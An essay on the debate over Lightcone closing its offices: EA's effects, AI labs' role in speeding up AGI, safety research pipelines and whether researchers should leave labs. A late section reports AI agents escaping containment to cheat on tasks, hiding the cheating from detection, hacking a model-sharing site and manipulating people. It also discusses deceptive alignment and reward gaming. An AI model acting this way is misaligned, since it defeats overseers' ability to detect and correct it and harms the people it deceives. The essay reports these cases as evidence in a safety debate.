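The reader was right that Pace had ranked institutions by the values they were built on, and an honest institute can still do damage by accident. But Habryka closed the office because of its possible effects on the world. David's point holds by that test, and MIRI, CFAR and FHI cannot be exempt from it just because their founders cared about truth. Habryka had already partly accepted this, since he held the rationality community, and not only EA, partly responsible for the three AI labs, but Pace's contrast between institutions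 is harder to defend.

The lives saved from malaria are weaker evidence here, because the office mainly served people working on existential risk. Another commenter doubted that saving those lives is enough to show that even EA's global health work is good overall. The commenter saw no good reason to assume that the expected effects on animals and the distant future add up to zero, as people do when they count only the lives saved. The total does depend on those effects, but this gives no reason to think that they are bad enough to cancel the expected benefit to people now, and the same doubt applies to almost anything anyone does.

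### What readers recognised

Many commenters thought Habryka and Pace had described real problems. A long-standing LessWrong user with an interest in EA saw many of the same patterns and was bothered by them. When someone asked why people might think less clearly in Berkeley, a commenter blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules. This commenter felt strong pressure to hold certain views and display "good judgement", and thought it had grown since FTX collapsed because money was scarcer and more projects were at risk.

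Habryka reported that influential people had privately asked him to delete LessWrong posts. On the EA Forum, one reader responded "yikes" and said they had always sensed that things were like this but had worried that they were being paranoid, and thought this had been bad for their mental health. Another reader was surprised and asked for a link to one of the posts. No link appears in the thread, so readers had only Habryka's account of what the requests were about.

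Another reader couldn't see why making LessWrong more respectable would narrow what people could discuss there. Someone replied that when a site looks mainstream, insiders and outsiders expect mainstream manners and start complaining about topics nobody had minded before.

JakubK found such complaints less convincing. He thought EA's preoccupation with its public image did little harm, and quoted the claim that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close. He warned against concluding that something is very harmful because it is disgusting.

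Habryka's remark about *Doing Good Better* resonated with one EA Forum reader, who had joined the movement for the "randomista" version the book described, built around charities tested in randomised trials. They had liked doing things that were definitely good alongside others doing the same, and felt that something else was now wearing that movement "as a mask". Others pointed to GiveWell, which recommends such charities, and one believed that global health still received the most money in EA. The reader conceded that saying this version of EA "doesn't exist" was too strong, and that seeing people build more powerful AI and call it EA upset them so much that they probably overlooked the rest. But they still thought EA would recruit very differently if it were a movement around GiveWell. Both sides can be right, since the replies were about where the money goes, while the reader was talking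 about finding like-minded people.

### Reform or wind down?

In September 2023 Habryka discussed his position with kave in *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad*, which he introduced as something like a chat log between friends. He said his thinking had changed a lot since the closure post, but he still had a deep sense that the ecosystem would make the world much worse. He compared himself to an employee of a company whose chief executive is easily manipulated, and said that however well he built LessWrong, AI companies might end up using it to recruit talent.

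Habryka would have liked to ignore the ecosystem and act on the world directly, but most of what he built depended on it. He said that if his main effect was to strengthen something harmful, he "should just go home or something". kave thought Habryka was underrating his influence. Habryka could steer LessWrong by moderating it, building features and choosing which posts to promote, so he was not helping people indiscriminately. Habryka replied that none of this would keep the site from feeding AI companies or help anyone notice the next FTX sooner. kave answered that he should worry about feeding AI companies, but should not reject a plan because it failed to help people notice the next FTX.

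They also discussed Habryka's habit of investigating misconduct. He thought much of his impact might come from it, but feared that people would draw him into campaigns against someone who had done nothing wrong, and that the social pressure would distort his views on alignment research too. When kave suggested acting less forcefully on doubtful evidence, Habryka replied that people mostly ignore half-hearted accusations. By the end he was considering a more modest plan: commenting on many of LessWrong's most popular posts until people trusted his judgement.

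Habryka was much harsher in a later LessWrong thread about whether the AI safety community seeks power. He wrote that most of what the wider EA and alignment ecosystem did was bad, and that he had taken actions, within reasonable bounds, "aimed at getting the EA community to shut down or disappear". Asked for examples, he mentioned a memo he had shared at a 2023 meeting of EA leaders, though he now considered parts of the memo wrong. He said he had also argued for firing various people and urged others to reconsider their ties to EA.

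One commenter asked Habryka why he didn't try to reform EA instead. He said he had spent about 40 per cent of the previous year and a half trying, with perhaps a small positive effect, and had found it exhausting. He still thought reform would be better than closure but believed that EA's leaders had little interest in it. When another commenter asked whether he wanted the global poverty and animal welfare groups to disappear too, he said that they mostly shared the same leadership and that what mattered was their effect on technology and the long-term future, which he thought was usually small. The commenter objected that the groups had begun to separate and that shared funding does not mean shared leadership. Habryka's reply would also answer David's point about malaria, but only for readers who agree that the long-term future outweighs the lives saved now.

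Habryka deactivated his EA Forum account in early March 2025. In a farewell message he thanked several commenters by name, but said he no longer saw a way for arguments made on the forum to change what EA did, especially in AI safety and its own governance. He thought a closed group of leaders with little record of intellectual work now determined the movement's identity. He had misgivings about its early years too, recalling that in 2015 he and his colleagues at CEA had routinely used "highly adversarial strategies" to control what people understood EA to be. He wrote that it seemed "we all made a difference," but that it was unclear whether the difference was good or bad.

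A CEA employee who worked on the forum thanked Habryka and said they would continue to collaborate behind the scenes. The employee had a better opinion of CEA than he did, though they admitted they were probably biased. They knew of at least two cases in which someone with power outside EA had acted on something they read on the forum. This is some evidence that writing there can matter, but Habryka had been talking about decisions inside EA. On those, the employee had only an impression that powerful people still read the forum and often felt unable to ignore criticism. One reader who shared many of Habryka's views thought this was a bad sign, because it meant leaders were reacting to a criticism's popularity rather than its quality. The employee agreed that this was not ideal, but preferred to err on the side of allowing more criticism.

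Habryka wrote on his profile page that his best guess was that EA was "causing large harm for the world" and that nobody in its leadership was in a position to fix it. The page still carried the statement in May 2026. He still thought many of EA's principles were important, but advised others to stop posting on the forum as well.

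## Arguments over whether Anthropic and other AI labs do more good than harm

Habryka's doubts about leadership extended to Anthropic, which had hired many people from the ecosystem. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he said the company's alignment plan was roughly that its people are the good guys, so they will do a lot of capabilities research to get "a seat at the table" when AI becomes really dangerous, and will then be more careful than everyone else there. He didn't think the plan was bound to fail, but it relied heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt hardly better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he thought, Anthropic only added another competitor to an arms race.

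Habryka was describing how little he knew, not accusing anyone at Anthropic of fraud. FTX's leaders had also come out of the community and professed its values, so that background could no longer reassure him. Better evidence would come from what a company does when safety requires it to give something up. Anthropic had not yet released a product when Habryka wrote his message in January 2023.

In the comments he said that Anthropic's aim of gaining influence over the other labs wasn't crazy, and he appreciated that the company pretended less than others to be doing only alignment research. One reader was surprised that nobody had mentioned a simpler motive for building powerful models, that Anthropic's people want to build a "God-AI" before anyone else does, but gave no evidence for it. The two motives would lead to different behaviour, since a company that wants influence doesn't need to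 be first.

Another reader broadly agreed with Habryka and Pace, and thought that people who don't go to extreme lengths to protect their integrity end up following the incentives around them, which destroys whatever good they might have done. But the reader found it hard to tell how much of what had gone wrong with AI was bad luck.

A third reader sometimes felt that worrying about AI risk had created the current situation, but still had quite a bit of trust in Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They contrasted these labs with Microsoft, which had just released the erratic chatbot Sydney, and argued that the world would be much worse off if careless companies had led the field instead. Most industry researchers they had met seemed to take safety seriously, though they admitted that their sample might be unusual or that these researchers might care more about their shares than about safety.

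Sydney is an awkward example for this defence because it ran on an OpenAI model. A careful lab that sells its technology to careless companies doesn't keep them out of the lead. The general argument also depends on who would have led instead, and when, which this reader did not try to estimate.

JakubK wanted to know who had power at the leading labs and what those people thought about AI risk, and he didn't know of any detailed analysis. He accepted that the community had helped found Anthropic but was less sure about OpenAI and DeepMind. He remembered an argument about EA-related conferences in OpenAI's case, and for DeepMind he recalled only that Yudkowsky had accidentally convinced one of the founders to work on AGI.

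Later reporting supports Habryka on Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, writes that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and that most early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them also from EA. The founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Two years after they founded Anthropic, Habryka was asking whether the same was true of them.

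### How could an office be responsible?

A commenter who recruited people in France to work on AI risk couldn't see why the community's part in founding OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, was a reason to close an office in 2023. Habryka replied that FTX had collapsed within the last six months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were central players in an arms race that was doing enormous harm. He added that getting people to work at those two companies, and otherwise supporting them, was "a huge component of the Lightcone Offices".

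The field-builder had not known this and thought the obvious response was to stop doing that part. The people they worked with in France wanted to slow the labs down or do alignment research. The field-builder had assumed that Lightcone turned away effective altruists with bad judgement, and felt that vague criticism of "field-building" harmed people like them while protecting whoever was doing the damage.

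JakubK had a similar difficulty, because he thought some projects that support the ecosystem could be helpful even if the ecosystem as a whole was harmful. He had the impression that people at the office strongly disapproved of shortening timelines, so he didn't see how the office would lead to more AGI labs. He also asked how an office could contribute to another FTX.

Pace answered the last question with a hypothetical story. A clever, charismatic person with horrible ethics gains good standing in the ecosystem and joins the office. Talented people go to work for this person expecting to do good, and the person then does something corrupt with them. The story is plausible given how Lightcone admitted members, but Pace did not name anyone who had used the office this way.

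Pace said Lightcone hadn't filtered its members because the office was meant to serve the whole EA community. He compared his position with working in the recruitment or marketing department of a large company, or in a branch that makes a different product. The department may run well, but its staff are still contributing to the company if the chief executive is stealing or another branch is cheating its customers. Although Pace had never worked at FTX or OpenAI, he expected such companies to keep indirectly capturing the resources he put into the ecosystem.

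A company's departments all earn money for the same owners, but the ecosystem has no common owner. The Lightcone Offices could help Anthropic only if people there went to work for it, did research it could use, or improved its reputation. So the comparison with a recruitment department is the most accurate one, and how far it holds depends on how many members went on to the labs and what they did there. Habryka and Pace's charge is believable because they knew the members, but they gave no figures, so nobody else could tell whether it concerned five people or fifty.

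The analogy is weaker as an answer to the field-builder, because a recruiter usually can't choose which branch gets the new staff. Lightcone decided who got a desk and could have refused people heading for the labs, but Pace had chosen to act as a custodian for the community instead. Any harm therefore resulted from the admission policy, and a stricter one might have avoided it.

### How much sooner will AGI arrive?

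Habryka wrote that the community had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that AGI would arrive noticeably later if the community had never existed. One sceptic, who had the impression from a past conversation that Habryka meant more than a decade, described how such an effect might work. In this account, worries about alignment help DeepMind and similar companies start early. These companies openly aim at AGI, which makes it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models, and their demand then leads to better algorithms and hardware sooner.

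The sceptic thought this would affect when serious work on AGI began much more than when it finished. Without the early labs, gamers would still have paid for the development of powerful graphics chips. As computing got cheaper, more people could have tried training large models, until one of them convinced an investor. The latecomers would then have advanced very quickly, because the hardware would already have existed.

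Even if the community had given AGI research a ten-year head start, the sceptic expected a world without the community to reach AGI less than four years after this one. That estimate would be wrong if progress had depended on a long sequence of ideas, each building on the last, because cheap chips don't help anyone skip those. The sceptic thought progress had come more from trying things at random and from better hardware. They also doubted that the head start was as long as ten years, and expected the other world to care even less about safety. On this view, the community had brought AGI forward by a few years, but in exchange several leading labs at least claimed to take safety seriously.

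Another commenter was "very angry about what happened" and estimated that the community had brought AGI forward by around five years. Habryka thought an average estimate of a decade was extreme, and gave about a 3 per cent chance that the speed-up was more than a decade. He did not think AGI was bound to come soon whatever anyone did, so he expected the details to matter.

Pace was surprised that the estimates were so low, because he had thought people meant 10 to 40 years. He said he would not trade LessWrong's whole history, including its explanation of the alignment problem, for five years, though he conceded that the trade might be right. He guessed that without LessWrong's writers, people would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into the alignment problem. He also said that in 2016 and 2017, when the site was almost dead, he had felt so much pressure not to say that OpenAI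 might be bad for the world that he could barely think about it with anyone else.

LessWrong did recover, from 1,303 posts in 2016 to 4,538 in 2022 by Pace's count, but the counts don't measure how much work on AI risk depended on those posts. Another reader listed researchers who they thought would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Yoshua Bengio. If so, the community deserves less blame for speeding up AI development.

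The experience of Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also bears on Pace's estimate. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) recalls playing down colleagues' warnings for years and turning to safety only when ChatGPT came out. He changed course because of progress in AI rather than arguments, which suggests that some of the effort Pace credited to LessWrong would have come anyway. But Bengio also wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them much earlier.

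The sceptic's limit of four years and the angry commenter's five are close, given how rough both estimates are. The two people disagreed mainly about how valuable the time was. A few more years would be very valuable if people used them to solve alignment or agree on rules, and much less valuable if almost nobody had been thinking about the problem when those years began.

### Noosphere89's dissent

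Noosphere89 thought that Habryka and Pace had done a lot of good. Noosphere89 had recently cut their own estimate of the chance of an AI disaster from 80 per cent to between 1 and 10 per cent, because they now believed that researchers can solve alignment by trial and error.

This strategy has two well-known obstacles. A system might pursue the wrong goal while pretending to share its makers' goal, so tests don't reveal the problem. Or it might learn to score well on whatever its makers measure without doing what they want, an example of Goodhart's law. Noosphere89 thought both fears were exaggerated. They cited a LessWrong debate about a proposed example of Goodhart's law, which was that shops sell bad air conditioners because buyers judge them by the wrong features. They thought the commenters had shown that even this hand-picked example probably didn't work.

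Noosphere89's main evidence against deception was a method called pretraining from human feedback. Developers usually apply RLHF after a language model has learned from a huge amount of text, whereas this method brings human preferences into that first stage. They argued that the model would then acquire a good goal before it was capable enough to deceive. The training text is also fixed in advance, so the model cannot influence it. They called the method the "holy grail" of alignment because its results seemed to improve as models grew, and gave a 50 to 70 per cent chance that developers would adopt it or a successor.

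One reader objected that models seemed to learn about the world before they learned what their overseers wanted, because developers trained them in that order. Noosphere89 replied that developers could change the order. That is a fair reply about what might be possible, but the benefit depends on labs making the change.

Another objection was that easy alignment would not show that Lightcone had done good. Someone else reconstructed the missing step, which was that Lightcone had helped bring in and train researchers who do practical experiments on alignment. If alignment is fairly easy, their work would make AI much safer, outweighing any help it gives to capabilities. If alignment is very hard, it would do little for safety while helping capabilities just as much.

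The reconstruction makes the argument valid, except that extra researchers would add little if alignment were so easy that any company would manage it during ordinary product development. Lightcone's contribution is greatest when alignment is hard enough to need those researchers but easy enough for their methods to work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges Anthropic similarly, saying that it is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those approaches. Noosphere89 nevertheless agreed with closing the office, and objected only to Habryka's and Pace's pessimism about AI as a reason for it.

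Events in 2026 count against the optimistic premise. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Bengio said the companies had "no convincing technical solutions". *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) mentions hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic models manipulating people on the internet. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

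These cases count against the idea that models learn the right goal early and so have no reason to deceive. They don't refute the case for trial and error, since hiding a cheat is much less serious than a lasting plan against a model's developers, and people discovered the cheating and can try to fix its cause. But trial and error works only if people notice failures and survive them. An estimate of the chance of disaster as low as 1 per cent is hard to defend when agents already try to avoid detection.

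Experts still disagree about how hard the rest of the alignment problem is. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, Anthropic's leaders think that aligning superhuman AI is probably not that hard, and that quick experiments work much better than clever attempts to think ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would take many years of slower progress. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

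### Does training safety researchers feed the labs?

In a 2026 LessWrong thread about capacity-building, meaning work that brings more people and skills into the field, one commenter worried about how many of those people end up in capabilities research. Another replied with an argument from MATS that each new safety researcher should matter more than each new capabilities researcher, because far fewer people work on safety. For example, if there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

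The same commenter quoted MATS's figures for its former participants. About 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control, 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently and 1.4 per cent were working on capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, that is about three people in capabilities for every hundred in safety. Someone from MATS later gave a higher figure of one capabilities job for every eight safety jobs, or about twelve for every hundred. But they thought one typical new safety researcher might make up for something like a hundred new capabilities researchers, though they didn't consider ten a crazy figure.

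These numbers make it unlikely that MATS mainly trains people to build more powerful models. They are a weaker answer to Habryka's complaint, because he objected to people joining OpenAI and Anthropic, and a safety researcher at Anthropic counts as a success in these figures. One critic in the thread argued that making today's systems behave well can help companies build stronger ones without producing methods that will still work on systems far more intelligent than people. If that happens often, counting safety jobs will overstate the benefit.

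Another participant suggested that capacity-building had probably done much more harm than good if it was responsible for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the labs as a harm must count the benefits just as broadly, including the community's long public record of worrying about AI and the help it gives people trying to work out what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Pace had made much the same argument for LessWrong in 2023.

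Habryka thought he could usually predict which capacity-building would be good and which would be bad. His rough test was whether a project mostly sends people to places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power, or instead gives them reasons to help others understand what is happening. By his own account of where its members went, the Lightcone Offices would do badly on this test.

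In another discussion, a Lightcone team member, apparently Habryka himself, was gloomier. They estimated that more than half of AI safety's talent works at the frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models, and thought that the labs' incentives largely determine how hard the field believes alignment to be. A commenter on Habryka's 2026 post *do not conquer what you cannot defend* wished that "we either conquered less, or had more of a plan" for defending what the community had gained.

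### Whether to stay at the labs

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Benton writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Bengio called on them to leave. He conceded in October 2026 that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claims that America must beat China and that each company must win because only it would use AI morally. Bengio has a stake in this, since he is recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit, which is trying to build AI that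 is safe by design. He does not explain in his letter what would happen inside the labs if the careful people left.

Amodei defends staying at the frontier with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success and other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He argues that Anthropic can thus make AI less risky than it would be if the company did not exist. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

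The story about recruits supports Bengio too, because if labs change their practices to attract a few candidates, they should also notice when candidates refuse to work for any of them. Amodei's comparison with a world without Anthropic needs an estimate of how much the company has sped up AI, which he doesn't give.

Amodei does offer evidence of restraint. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him on delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security around it. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This kind of sacrifice was missing from the record in early 2023. But the delay is short compared with the years that Lifland thinks necessary, and Habryka once guessed that ChatGPT alone brought AGI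 8 to 16 weeks closer.

Critics now also have a longer record to examine. A summary in the EA Forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes a post accusing Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly weakening safety commitments, misleading stakeholders and lobbying against strong regulation. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* instead disputes the leaders' beliefs about AI. Its writer has argued with Anthropic's employees for years and thinks the leaders are at least reasonably earnest. Earnest leadership would address Habryka's worry about character, but the leaders could still build something dangerous if they are wrong about how hard alignment is.

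Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders have to trust its leaders to recognize this and stop, as Habryka complained. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could make some of that trust unnecessary if they are free to publish what they find. Lifland would not wait for their findings. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume only if those talks fail and China seems determined to race.
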